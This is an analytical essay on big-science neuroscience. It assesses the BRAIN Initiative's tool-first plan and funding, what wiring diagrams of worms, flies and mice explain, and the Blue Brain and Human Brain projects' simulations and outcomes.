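NIH asked a working group led by Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome to turn the president's announcement into a plan. Donoghue and two other signatories of the *Science* article served in the group. Its report, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), proposed a ten-year programme starting in fiscal year 2016. The first five years would focus mainly on developing technology and the next five mainly on combining the new technologies to make discoveries, though the group expected some of both throughout. The report recommended that annual spending rise to $400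 million in the first half and continue at $500 million in the second.

The group compared scientists using the new recording technology to Galileo looking at the sky through a telescope, and expected "entirely new, unexpected discoveries". But it also planned for toolmakers and experimenters to test each new method together, over several rounds, before NIH helped to distribute it.

Yuste's own career shows why this is sensible. In 1988 he stained slices of rat brain with a dye that reveals calcium, which enters neurons when they fire, and saw the cells blinking. His colleague Larry Katz suspected that an old lamp was flickering. But when Yuste added a poison that stops neurons from firing, the blinking stopped, so it was coming from the cells. Later, at Bell Labs, he worked across the corridor from Winfried Denk, who had just invented the two-photon microscope. In Yuste's words, Denk "had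 a microscope looking for a problem", and Yuste needed a microscope like that to study how calcium behaves in the tiny spines on a neuron's branches.

The working group also broadened the original proposal. Large-scale recording became one of seven goals, alongside the wiring that Mitra had asked for. A second working group assessed progress halfway through, in NIH's *BRAIN Initiative 2.0* (2019):

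| Goal | Assessment in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Identify the brain's cell types and give researchers access to them | Faster than anticipated |
| Map circuits, from single synapses to whole brains | Substantial progress |
| Record neural activity on a large scale | Good progress |
| Alter circuits precisely, to test what causes behaviour | Considerable progress |
| Develop theory and methods of data analysis | Many goals achieved |
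| Study the human brain and treat its disorders | Poised for much progress |
| Combine all of these to explain cognition and behaviour | Growth likely in the second half |

The most enthusiastic assessment was of a catalogue. The second group mostly listed opportunities for the last goal, which the first group had considered the most important. We would expect roughly this result five years into a plan that puts tools first, so it isn't evidence for or against the plan.

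### New tools and their users

The catalogue of cell types was the programme's largest single project when it began. According to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, NIH started a network of laboratories for it in 2017 and planned to spend $250 million over five years. In the Society for Neuroscience's *BRAIN Initiative Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary*, John Ngai, the programme's director, said the project produced comprehensive inventories of cells in mouse, monkey and human brains. He also cited the wiring diagram of the whole fruit fly brain, to which BRAIN-funded researchers contributed.

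Recording improved faster than the 2013 targets required. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, credits BRAIN money with helping to scale up calcium imaging, and cites reports of a million mouse neurons recorded at once. Alivisatos and colleagues had expected to reach that number in 2028. But they wanted to follow activity millisecond by millisecond, and calcium rises and falls much more slowly than a neuron's voltage. Fairhall also praises Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that record from many neurons directly, but attributes them to an international consortium, so they can't be credited simply to the BRAIN Initiative. The intelligence research agency IARPA, not NIH, funded MICrONS, a $100 million project to map the wiring of a piece of mouse visual cortex.

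Several BRAIN-funded teams discovered a need for shared tools while developing implants that stimulate the brain, because they kept running into the same obstacles. In *From the BRAIN Director*, Ngai describes how they formed the OpenMind Consortium, which NIH also funds. The consortium shares resources that no single laboratory had much reason to build: software for recording from patients at home, and paperwork that other teams can adapt when they ask regulators for permission to run a trial.

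Evidence that other laboratories use the programme's tools is harder to find than evidence that the tools exist. Ngai writes that many neuroscientists, inside and outside the programme, use FlyWire, the online platform for the fly wiring diagram, to explore circuits, but he doesn't say how many. NIH has also given its grantees access to OpenScope, a shared facility at the Allen Institute in Seattle that runs experiments for outside researchers. The Allen Institute developed OpenScope, so NIH deserves credit only for widening access to it.

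### The staff's own evaluation

*The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025, *eLife*) gives the most detailed figures. It examines about $1 billion of awards made from 2014 to 2023 for research on neural circuits. NIH had separated this work from most technology development in 2015, so the evaluation provides little evidence about the programme's microscopes and electrodes. It does cover $65 million for computational tools, which included theories, models and mathematical methods. Applicants for these awards had to have prospective users evaluate the tools.

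For comparison, Bader and colleagues took 127 ordinary R01 grants in similar fields, which had led to 2,095 papers. They counted citations, and also used a measure that allows for differences between subjects:

*relative citation ratio = a paper's citations ÷ citations typical for its topic and year*

A paper with 30 citations on a topic where 20 is typical scores 1.5. The medians were:

| Type of award | Papers per award | Citations per award | Relative citation ratio per paper |
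|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R01 (comparison) | 9 | 191 | 1.1 |
| Large team | 25 | 669 | 2.6 |
| Large team, exploratory | 9 | 132 | 1.5 |
| Small project | 4 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Small project, exploratory | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Human brain | 6 | 73 | 1.9 |
| Human brain, exploratory | 11 | 212 | 2.5 |
| Computational tools | 9 | 79 | 1.2 |

Every type of BRAIN award has a higher ratio than the R01s, but only two have more citations per award. The age of the papers probably explains part of this difference. Several BRAIN award types date from 2017 or later, while the comparison grants go back to 2014, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Only the ratio corrects for a paper's year of publication.

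Bader and colleagues originally compared BRAIN papers only with the median for their topics. They added the R01s as a comparison after a reviewer of the preprint pointed out that research good enough to win any grant might beat that median. The R01s' ratio of 1.1 suggests that winning a grant does not account for most of the difference. The R01s are only a loose match, though, because they include molecular research and studies of particular diseases, which the circuit awards exclude.

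One result looks doubtful. Bader and colleagues report a median of 195 citations per million dollars for the large teams, against 117 for the R01s, and conclude that the programme was an efficient use of money. But by their own figures, the 22 team awards cost $280.7 million, an average of about $12.8 million each. Dividing the median of 669 citations by that average gives about 52 citations per million dollars. A median of ratios need not match a median divided by an average, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

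The computational tools have the lowest relative citation ratio of all the BRAIN awards, barely above that of the R01s. But citations are a poor measure of a tool's use, because a laboratory that runs a program to extract neurons' activity from video may cite a later paper, the software itself, or nothing. Renewals are a flawed measure too, because a team that finishes a useful tool may have no reason to ask for a second grant. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off tool can have many users without leading to wide citation or a related award, and say this is especially likely for the computational tools and the exploratory small projects. Only 13% of those small projects led to the larger BRAIN award intended to follow them, compared with 59% of the exploratory team awards.

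The same argument could excuse a tool that nobody uses, so it needs independent evidence that the tool is used. Bader and colleagues counted "stars" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that software for analysing calcium imaging was among the most popular. A star shows that somebody liked a program, but not that a laboratory relied on it or learned anything from it. Counting the laboratories that run each tool, and the results they could not have obtained without it, would provide much better evidence.

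All the evaluators worked for NIH, and several managed the awards they were judging. They also support their conclusions with an informal poll of the programme's directors. Other researchers can recompute the publication figures from public records, but not the GitHub analysis, because its code draws on confidential NIH systems. The table is therefore more trustworthy than the evaluators' praise for the programme.

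### Awash in data

Adrienne Fairhall, who helped write the 2019 review, agrees that the programme gave neuroscientists a much better technological base, but she observes that nobody yet understands brains well enough to explain basic functions such as memory. Her best example is MindScope, a project outside the programme that the Allen Institute began in 2012 to find out how cells in the mouse's visual system give rise to perception. Its researchers described the cell types more completely than anyone had before and released a large public record of the cells' responses. Hundreds of papers from the institute and dozens from elsewhere have reported on the data, but an explanation of perception is "still elusive".

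Fairhall thinks large projects drift towards collecting data because such progress is easy to count. A team can report how many neurons it has recorded more easily than how many questions it has answered. Interpretability researchers can similarly count the features they have labelled. Large projects also have to fix their methods early to keep the data consistent, which makes it hard to follow up an interesting result. Fairhall attributes the BRAIN Initiative's main successes to avoiding this by funding many laboratories with competing ideas. She would now fund observatories, where outside scientists propose experiments and a central staff carries them out.

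The 2019 working group had a similar worry. It wrote that neuroscientists were "awash in data" and that interpreting the data remained a major challenge. Ngai is more optimistic. He says researchers are learning how people form and retrieve memories, and have found signals that predict chronic pain and obsessive-compulsive disorder. He also points to early successes with devices that turn a paralysed person's brain activity into speech. These are impressive uses of the tools, but a device can decode intended words without anyone knowing how the brain produces them, and probes of neural networks have the same limitation.

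Understanding may simply need more time, as it did after the invention of the microscope. A decade's delay is weak evidence about how useful the new instruments will eventually be, but stronger evidence about the plan, which projected that discovery would become the main focus after five years.

### Did discovery get its turn?

Researchers were already pursuing discoveries when the first phase began. NIH funded circuit research from 2014, and the awards that Bader and colleagues examined had to combine behaviour, neural activity and quantitative analysis. In 2019, just before the planned shift to the second phase, the second working group's first suggestion was to continue supporting technology development and targeted studies of circuits. It also proposed large "transformative projects" and gave five examples. Three were tools or catalogues: methods for reaching particular cell types, a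 map of the entire mouse brain and an atlas of human brain cells. The other two started from questions, such as how the brain uses memories.

The programme's funding then became unreliable. Its budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, the third year of the discovery phase, and fell to $402 million in 2024. Ngai attributes the fall to a cut in regular funding and to changes in the payments scheduled under the 21st Century Cures Act, a law that supplied part of the programme's money. In 2025 Congress reduced the Cures Act payments for brain research and precision medicine by a combined $280 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The programme's budget fell to $321 million that year. It rose to $429 million in 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience (2026).

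A cut like the one in 2024 does most harm to new research, because an agency has usually promised part of its budget to projects already under way:

*money for new projects = budget − money already promised*

If NIH had already promised a hypothetical $200 million of each year's budget, the money for new projects would have fallen by 58%, from $480 million to $202 million, although the whole budget fell by only 41%. Ngai reported that the programme funded about 60% fewer projects in 2024.

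The recovery in 2026 may not last. Of that year's $429 million, $195 million came from the Cures Act, and NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* confirms that this source expires after the 2026 fiscal year. Unless Congress replaces it, about $234 million a year will remain. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million instead. More money might not fund many more grants, because NIH has been paying for several years of a project at once. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* (2026) warned that this could limit the number of awards. By September 2026, some applicants had only about a month to prepare a proposal, which a former recipient called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative*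 (2026).

The cuts only partly explain the slow progress in understanding the brain. From 2023 to 2025 the programme received $1.4 billion, close to the $1.5 billion the first working group had recommended for those years, although inflation had reduced what the money could buy. The uneven timing of the funding probably did more damage than the shortfall in the total, because a laboratory cannot easily start a five-year study when the programme's budget may halve in two years.

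The programme is good evidence that a funder can plan tools when it can say what they should do, such as record a million neurons. It is much weaker evidence about whether tools should come first. Toolmakers and experimenters worked side by side from the start, and money for new projects shrank during the discovery phase. No programme of similar size began with questions about behaviour, so neuroscientists have nothing to compare it with.

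## Whether a complete wiring diagram explains a nervous system

Partha Mitra objected to the Brain Activity Map partly because it neglected the connections between neurons. A map of those connections, called a connectome, shows the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to each other. Researchers published the first connectome in 1986 and have finished several much larger ones since 2023, so there is now good evidence about how much such a map explains.

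### From slices to a map

An electron microscope can show the finest branches of neurons, but only in very thin slices of tissue, so researchers have to cut up the brain and reassemble it from pictures. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project did this with about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. The team cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it risked losing several slices in a row. Five automated microscopes then took pictures for about six months. In 1979, Francis Crick had used a wiring diagram of this much brain tissue, along with a record of how all its neurons fire, as an example of something impossible to obtain.

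Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. One method starts from a single pixel and finds the rest of the same object (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The software sometimes merges two cells or loses a thin branch, so people have to proofread its work. For the adult fly brain, Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that fly laboratories began by proofreading the neurons they wanted to study. Central teams and volunteers corrected most of the rest.

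The largest map of a whole nervous system so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026).

| Map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | 302 | About 10,000 |
| Fly larva (2023) | About 3,000 | About 500,000 |
| Female fly brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
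| Piece of mouse cortex (2025) | Over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | About 500 million |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | About 166,700 | 125 million |

Even a finished map has gaps. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the female fly's brain contains about 130 million synapses, but their map assigns fewer than half of these to pairs of neurons.

Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is about half an hour per neuron, assuming a 1,800-hour working year. At the same rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years, so larger maps depend on software that makes fewer mistakes.

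### Forty years with the worm

The 1986 map showed the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. John White made it with two other colleagues and Sydney Brenner, whose remark about techniques became the tool-builders' slogan. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) reviewed what biologists had learned from the map.

The map was useful straight away. A worm speeds up when touched lightly on the tail and backs away when touched on the head. Researchers used the map to choose neurons, killed them with a laser and watched whether the worm still responded. This identified the neurons that detect the touch, those that pass the signal on and those that drive the movement. Other groups used the same approach to study feeding and egg-laying. By 2013, more than 60% of the worm's neuron types had a known role in at least one behaviour.

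But researchers could not work out the circuits from the map alone. The neurons that detect touch on the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, and only one of those classes is essential for the response. That class receives two chemical synapses and two gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) from the touch neurons. For touch on the head, two of 58 synapses provide the key link. Choosing the neurons with the most synapses would have picked the wrong ones, and Bargmann and Marder report that early guesses about how information flows through the worm were largely incorrect.

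### One diagram, many circuits

Cornelia Bargmann, who later helped lead the planning of the BRAIN Initiative, and Eve Marder argued that such guesses fail because one wiring diagram allows many different patterns of activity. Much of their evidence comes from the small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. The cluster produces two rhythms, and many of its neurons can switch from one to the other. Neuromodulators, chemicals that include dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides, can alter every neuron and synapse in the cluster. A synapse may have no effect under one mixture of these chemicals and a strong effect under another. Neuromodulators can also drift well beyond where a neuron releases them, so an electron microscope cannot show which cells they reach.

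Some wiring is ambiguous even without neuromodulators. One pair of sensory neurons in the worm detects a scent given off by other worms. These neurons' chemical synapses make the worm avoid the scent, while their gap junctions make it more likely to join the other worms. Both sets of connections are always present, and the worm's circumstances determine which has more influence.

The properties of individual cells matter too. In one experiment, researchers used a computer to link two crab neurons so that each inhibited the other, and the pair began to fire in turn. The researchers could change the speed of this rhythm without changing the wiring diagram, by altering either the strength of the artificial synapses or one of the electrical currents in the cells.

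Bargmann and Marder expected large wiring maps to bring surprises, and they credited the worm's map with letting different laboratories combine their results on the same identified neurons. But they argued that researchers would also have to record from circuits, perturb them and model them.

### Adding a task to the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested how far they could get without recording from any neurons. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It consists of similar columns repeated across the eye, so they combined maps of small pieces and repeated the wiring over 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The weight of a connection is

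*w = s × a × n*

The number of synapses, *n*, comes from the map. The sign *s* is +1 if the connection excites the receiving cell and −1 if it inhibits it, and the researchers inferred it mainly from data on gene activity. The strength of a single synapse, *a*, is unknown, but they assumed it is the same for all connections between the same two types of cell. They also had to find two electrical properties for each type. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million for a model without the map.

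To choose those numbers, they trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, much as engineers train an artificial neural network. They trained 50 models this way and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Some cells respond more when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The ten models' typical prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also identified the fly's two well-known families of motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5.

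The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still predicted which cells respond more strongly to brighter or darker light, but they were poor at predicting responses to the direction of motion. Training on the task did not help much if the models were given only which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring. The wiring and the signs of the connections were therefore enough to predict light or dark preference, but predicting responses to direction also required training on a task.

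The wiring and the task together did not determine how every cell type responds. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it preferred upward motion, in others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The models in which it correctly preferred upward motion had the lowest average error on the task, but only by 0.4% (5.297 against 5.316 for those in which it preferred downward motion). Recording from this cell type would have identified the correct group and also shown how two of its input cell types respond.

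The task came from earlier research. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, so Lappalainen and colleagues had good reason to think this circuit detects motion. Someone with a map of an unfamiliar part of the brain would have to guess what it does, and training a model on the wrong task could produce confident but wrong predictions.

### Stimulating the worm one neuron at a time

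In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how the worm's neurons affect one another, which could only be inferred from its wiring diagram. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of those pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through other cells.

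The results partly agreed with the map. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no path to them on the map.

For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues used the connectome to simulate how signals would spread along every path, and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. They scored the fit as

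*R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)*

A perfect prediction scores 1. The simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Wrong assumptions about the strength and sign of each synapse might have caused part of the error. The researchers therefore fitted both to their own measurements, without adding any connections that the map lacked. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

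The team suspected that signals travelling outside the synapses caused the mismatch between the map and their measurements, as Bargmann and Marder's argument would suggest. Measurements from 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally came closer to the map's predictions. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in the other worms but not in the mutants. These pairs probably communicate only by chemicals that diffuse between cells. Such signals explain only part of the mismatch, though, because the measurements from the mutants still matched the map poorly.

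The worms in the experiment could not move around, and the engineered strain is much less active than ordinary worms even when free to move. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. These limitations do not easily explain the pairs of neurons that have a direct synapse but no measurable effect on each other.

### Why the fly did better

The two studies are compatible because they used different standards. Lappalainen and colleagues mostly tested which stimuli a cell prefers, while Randi and colleagues tested how strongly each neuron affects every other. A model can correctly predict every cell's preferences and still be badly wrong about the size of the responses.

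The circuits also differ. The fly's motion pathway repeats the same wiring hundreds of times, and biologists already knew its function. The 188 neurons in the worm's head control many behaviours, and Randi and colleagues note that the animal's small size may make diffusing chemicals unusually effective. The fly model left out neuromodulators and electrical synapses. Its success suggests that they matter less for detecting motion, but they may still be important in the rest of the brain.

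Sparse wiring probably helped too. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The typical correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.85 when neurons had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Interpretability researchers don't need to estimate connection strengths, since they have every weight.

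Randi and colleagues also made a catalogue. They stimulated neurons in a mostly random order, with no hypothesis about particular cells, and their atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes another catalogue, a draft map of which neurons can signal to which by neuropeptides. Biologists have hardly studied several of its most connected neurons. The history of worm research is therefore a better argument against relying on an anatomical map alone than against making catalogues.

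### Questions and browsing

The worm's map helped when researchers wanted to explain a particular behaviour and could test their ideas by killing neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues could use the fly's map to predict responses to motion once they gave their model a task. The mouse data fit the same pattern. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, asked whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect, as earlier work had found within small parts of the cortex.

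Similar neurons might connect only because they lie close together. To test this, Ding and colleagues compared the cells each neuron connects to with "bystanders", cells whose branches come within five thousandths of a millimetre of its output fibre without forming a synapse. The connected cells had more similar responses than the bystanders, both within and between areas of the cortex. Proofreading limited the study to 148 sending neurons, out of a map with over 200,000 cells. But the comparison still depended on the full map, because a team that had traced only the neurons it cared about would have had no bystanders.

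People have also made discoveries by exploring a map with no narrow hypothesis. By comparing the male fly's map with the earlier female one, researchers found that neurons specific to one sex, or different in the two, are concentrated in regions involved in decisions rather than in those that handle sensation or movement. These neurons make up just under 5% of the male brain's neurons, but 12% of its neurons are wired differently from the female's. Earlier studies had mostly looked at one type of cell at a time and could not have shown this. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the female map with an earlier partial map of another fly. One fly had almost twice as many cells as the other of the most common type in a region needed for learning. Strong connections were largely the same in both flies, but the exact number of synapses varied surprisingly widely, so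 it is risky to read too much into small differences on a map of one animal.

These are discoveries about structure, which a map shows directly. Browsing a map has been less conclusive about function. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six types of cell help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. The prediction is specific and might not have occurred to anyone without the map, but testing it requires recordings from the cells.

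Analyses of the same map can support opposite conclusions. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, some researchers found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread easily throughout it. The paper's model suggests instead that small groups of neurons work largely independently, so stimulating one group has little effect outside it. To find out which is right, researchers would have to perturb real neurons.

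The pattern therefore holds for explanations of what circuits do but not for discoveries about how brains are built, and it rests on only a handful of prominent studies. A map's makers can still help later users explain what circuits do by recording neural activity before they slice the brain. The MICrONS team did this with its mouse, and without those recordings Ding and colleagues could not have compared the neurons' responses with their wiring. Nobody can now record from the fly that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped, so anyone testing Seung's prediction will have to use other flies and assume that they are wired in much the same way.

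## Simulating a brain from its parts: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

A wiring diagram leaves out how strong each synapse is and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to simulate a whole brain on a computer, including these details as well as the wiring. He launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005, and it became the basis of a much larger European programme, the Human Brain Project.

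### Markram's case

Researchers can build a bottom-up simulation of brain tissue without first deciding what the tissue is for. They measure what kinds of neuron the tissue contains, how many there are of each and how they connect, and use general rules to fill in whatever they could not measure. Then they run the model and look for activity like that of a real brain.

Markram compared the measuring stage to cataloguing a piece of rainforest, according to New Atlas. He did not expect to measure everything. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram, Muller and colleagues doubt that experiments alone can supply enough data, but argue that different measurements constrain one another. For example, researchers who know the shapes and positions of neurons can predict which ones lie close enough to connect.

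Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* describes the plan for the finished simulation to be a shared instrument. Scientists around the world would book time on the simulated brain and run virtual experiments, including drug trials. Markram often gave medical reasons for building it. In Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, he says that mental disorders affect two billion people and that today's drugs for them are "largely empirical".

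In July 2009, Henry Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that it could happen within ten years. He said that if it worked, he would send a hologram to give a talk (Fildes, *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*). Ten years later, Orbiter (2019) wrote that he "did not succeed."

### A grain of rat cortex

Blue Brain published its first major result in 2015, ten years after it began. Markram and colleagues had modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex of a two-week-old rat, in a region that handles touch from the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

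| Part of the model | What the team measured | How it filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of neurons | 1,009 cells traced in full, of 55 types | Made copies with slightly altered branches |
| Electrical behaviour | Recordings from over 3,900 cells | Adjusted up to 13 kinds of ion channel until each model cell fired like its type |
| Connections | Density of contact points, and a few well-studied pairs of types | Applied rules that predicted 1,941 kinds of connection |
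| Strength of synapses | A small number of kinds of connection | Used averages for broad classes, such as excitatory cells connecting to inhibitory ones |

Rules determined much of the model's wiring. When the team placed the cells in a virtual block, the cells' branches came close enough to touch at about 638 million points. Real neurons form synapses at only a small share of such points, so an algorithm deleted about 94% of the points. It removed some at random and others because they belonged to connections with too few contacts, until the remainder matched the densities measured in real tissue.

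The published synaptic strengths also needed correcting, because they made the simulated neurons respond too weakly to one another. The team raised them, roughly threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the responses for nine kinds of connection matched experiments. The team then checked ten other kinds and found a correlation of 0.6 between simulated and real responses. These nineteen kinds are about 1% of those in the model.

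### What the model reproduced

Markram and colleagues then tested whether the model could reproduce results from experiments on living animals without being adjusted to fit them. When they simulated a flick to one whisker, inhibitory cells generally fired before excitatory ones, as they do in rats, although fewer cells went quiet than in the real experiment. Some neurons fired in step with the whole population and others fired largely independently of it, as another laboratory had reported. Groups of three neurons also fired in precisely timed sequences that resembled recordings from real cortex.

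The team did have to choose how much calcium surrounded the cells, which affects how readily synapses release their chemicals. The neurons fired in bursts together at high levels and more independently at low levels. The simulation reproduced the findings from living animals only near the switch between these two states. The timed sequences, for example, appeared at 1.25 millimolar but not at 1.0. Yet the paper gives the reported range in living animals as 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as they fall asleep.

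The calcium simulations also led to a successful prediction. Slices of cortex in a dish often produce slow bursts of activity. In the model, these bursts disappeared when the team lowered the calcium, and the same thing happened when they tried it in real slices. The model had already exposed a problem in published neuron counts. Earlier studies had found 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the known number of synapses, so the team made a new count and found about 109,000. This is good evidence for Markram's view that assembling data from many experiments can reveal errors that no single experiment would.

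It is much weaker evidence that the model explains the cortex. MindBlog's *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (2015) objected that the model's wiring is static, whereas real wiring keeps changing. Markram and colleagues list this among their omissions, along with neuromodulators and the brain's non-neuronal cells. They estimate that about 80% of the synapses on the modelled neurons come from cells outside the block, and they replaced most of that input with a steady electrical current. Their rules for connecting neurons use only the neurons' types, shapes and positions, so they leave out the preference for partners with similar responses that Ding and colleagues later found in mice.

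Some of the results did not need such a detailed model. In the simulation, excitatory and inhibitory signals rise and fall together and largely cancel out, which helps explain why cortical neurons often fire independently. A simpler theoretical model had shown in 2010 that this could happen. Lappalainen and colleagues could test whether their fly model detected motion, but the simulated rat cortex had no task to perform, so nobody could judge how well it worked. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) praised the "Herculean effort" but left open what it would contribute.

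### Twenty million ways to make a rhythm

Even a perfect match between a simulation and a recording would not prove that the simulation has the right parts. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this with the small circuit that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The researchers modeled one of its rhythms, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order, using one model neuron for each group and seven synapses to link them.

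They tried five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely, and the other three could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

*5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000*

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range seen in the lobsters, and 452,516 circuits passed. These included every combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The researchers also picked three of these circuits and, for each, found hundreds of others that differed from it by less than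 10% on all 15 features. Even among these close matches, most of the synapses varied over their full range.

A researcher who built just one of those 452,516 circuits and saw a realistic rhythm might easily conclude that its synapses had the right strengths. The risk of this mistake is probably greater in a circuit of 31,000 neurons, although Blue Brain based many of its values on measurements. Markram and colleagues built 42 versions of their circuit, using the dimensions and cell densities of five rats and their average. All 42 behaved similarly, so the results do not depend on exactly where each cell lies. But all the versions used the same rules, so their agreement does not show that the rules are correct.

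In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether Prinz and colleagues had shown that real animals differ so widely, since a circuit that works in a computer may never occur in a lobster. That is a fair objection to a claim about lobsters, but modellers still cannot tell from a matching rhythm which of the working circuits they have.

Prinz and colleagues' search also showed that the strength of the seventh synapse does matter. It was more than weak in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed the strict test, and it is weak in real animals too. They could see this only because they had compared millions of circuits with a particular question in mind.

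### From a simulated brain to a shared platform

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two ten-year "flagships", each with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The other was for graphene research. The Commission was to provide only about half of this money, according to Frégnac and Laurent (2014) in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*. The rest had to come from laboratories that won grants elsewhere and then joined the project on its managers' terms.

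Markram's team began work that October. Within months, the project's board announced plans to cut back experimental neuroscience and dissolve the part that studied cognition, and the 18 scientists leading it resigned. On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. The signatories included Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel prize later that year, and Winfried Denk, the inventor of the two-photon microscope. They called the project's approach "overly narrow" and criticised its management. If a review could not fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to individual investigators, and they threatened to boycott the partner projects that were supposed to supply half the budget.

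The project's members replied that they were "saddened" by a letter that divided the field, and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. A mediation committee reported in March 2015. According to Nautilus, it called for a total overhaul of the scientific goals but wanted to keep the project, because its work on databases, computing and theory might prove useful. Committee member Peter Dayan, who had signed the open letter, called the simulation "scientifically misguided" but agreed with Markram that neuroscientists needed a better way to find out what others had already discovered.

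The Human Brain Project increasingly put its effort into shared infrastructure and built EBRAINS, an online platform that gives researchers data, brain atlases, models and computing power. The project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024, and neither had simulated a human brain.

### Judging the result

Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) reviewed the project for the Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* and praised its "impressive results". The project had received €607 million from the EU, involved more than 500 researchers and produced over 3,000 publications. The reviewers highlighted a detailed atlas of the human brain, two computer systems with brain-inspired hardware, and software that models individual patients' brains. Doctors are testing the software in a clinical trial for epilepsy.

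The Human Brain Project's specific objective is described as building a research infrastructure, which is much easier to achieve than the simulated brain Markram had advertised. Nine of the project's 15 performance indicators exceeded their targets, especially those that counted institutions using or contributing to the EBRAINS platform. Such indicators are reasonable for a platform, but they do not measure whether anyone understands the brain better.

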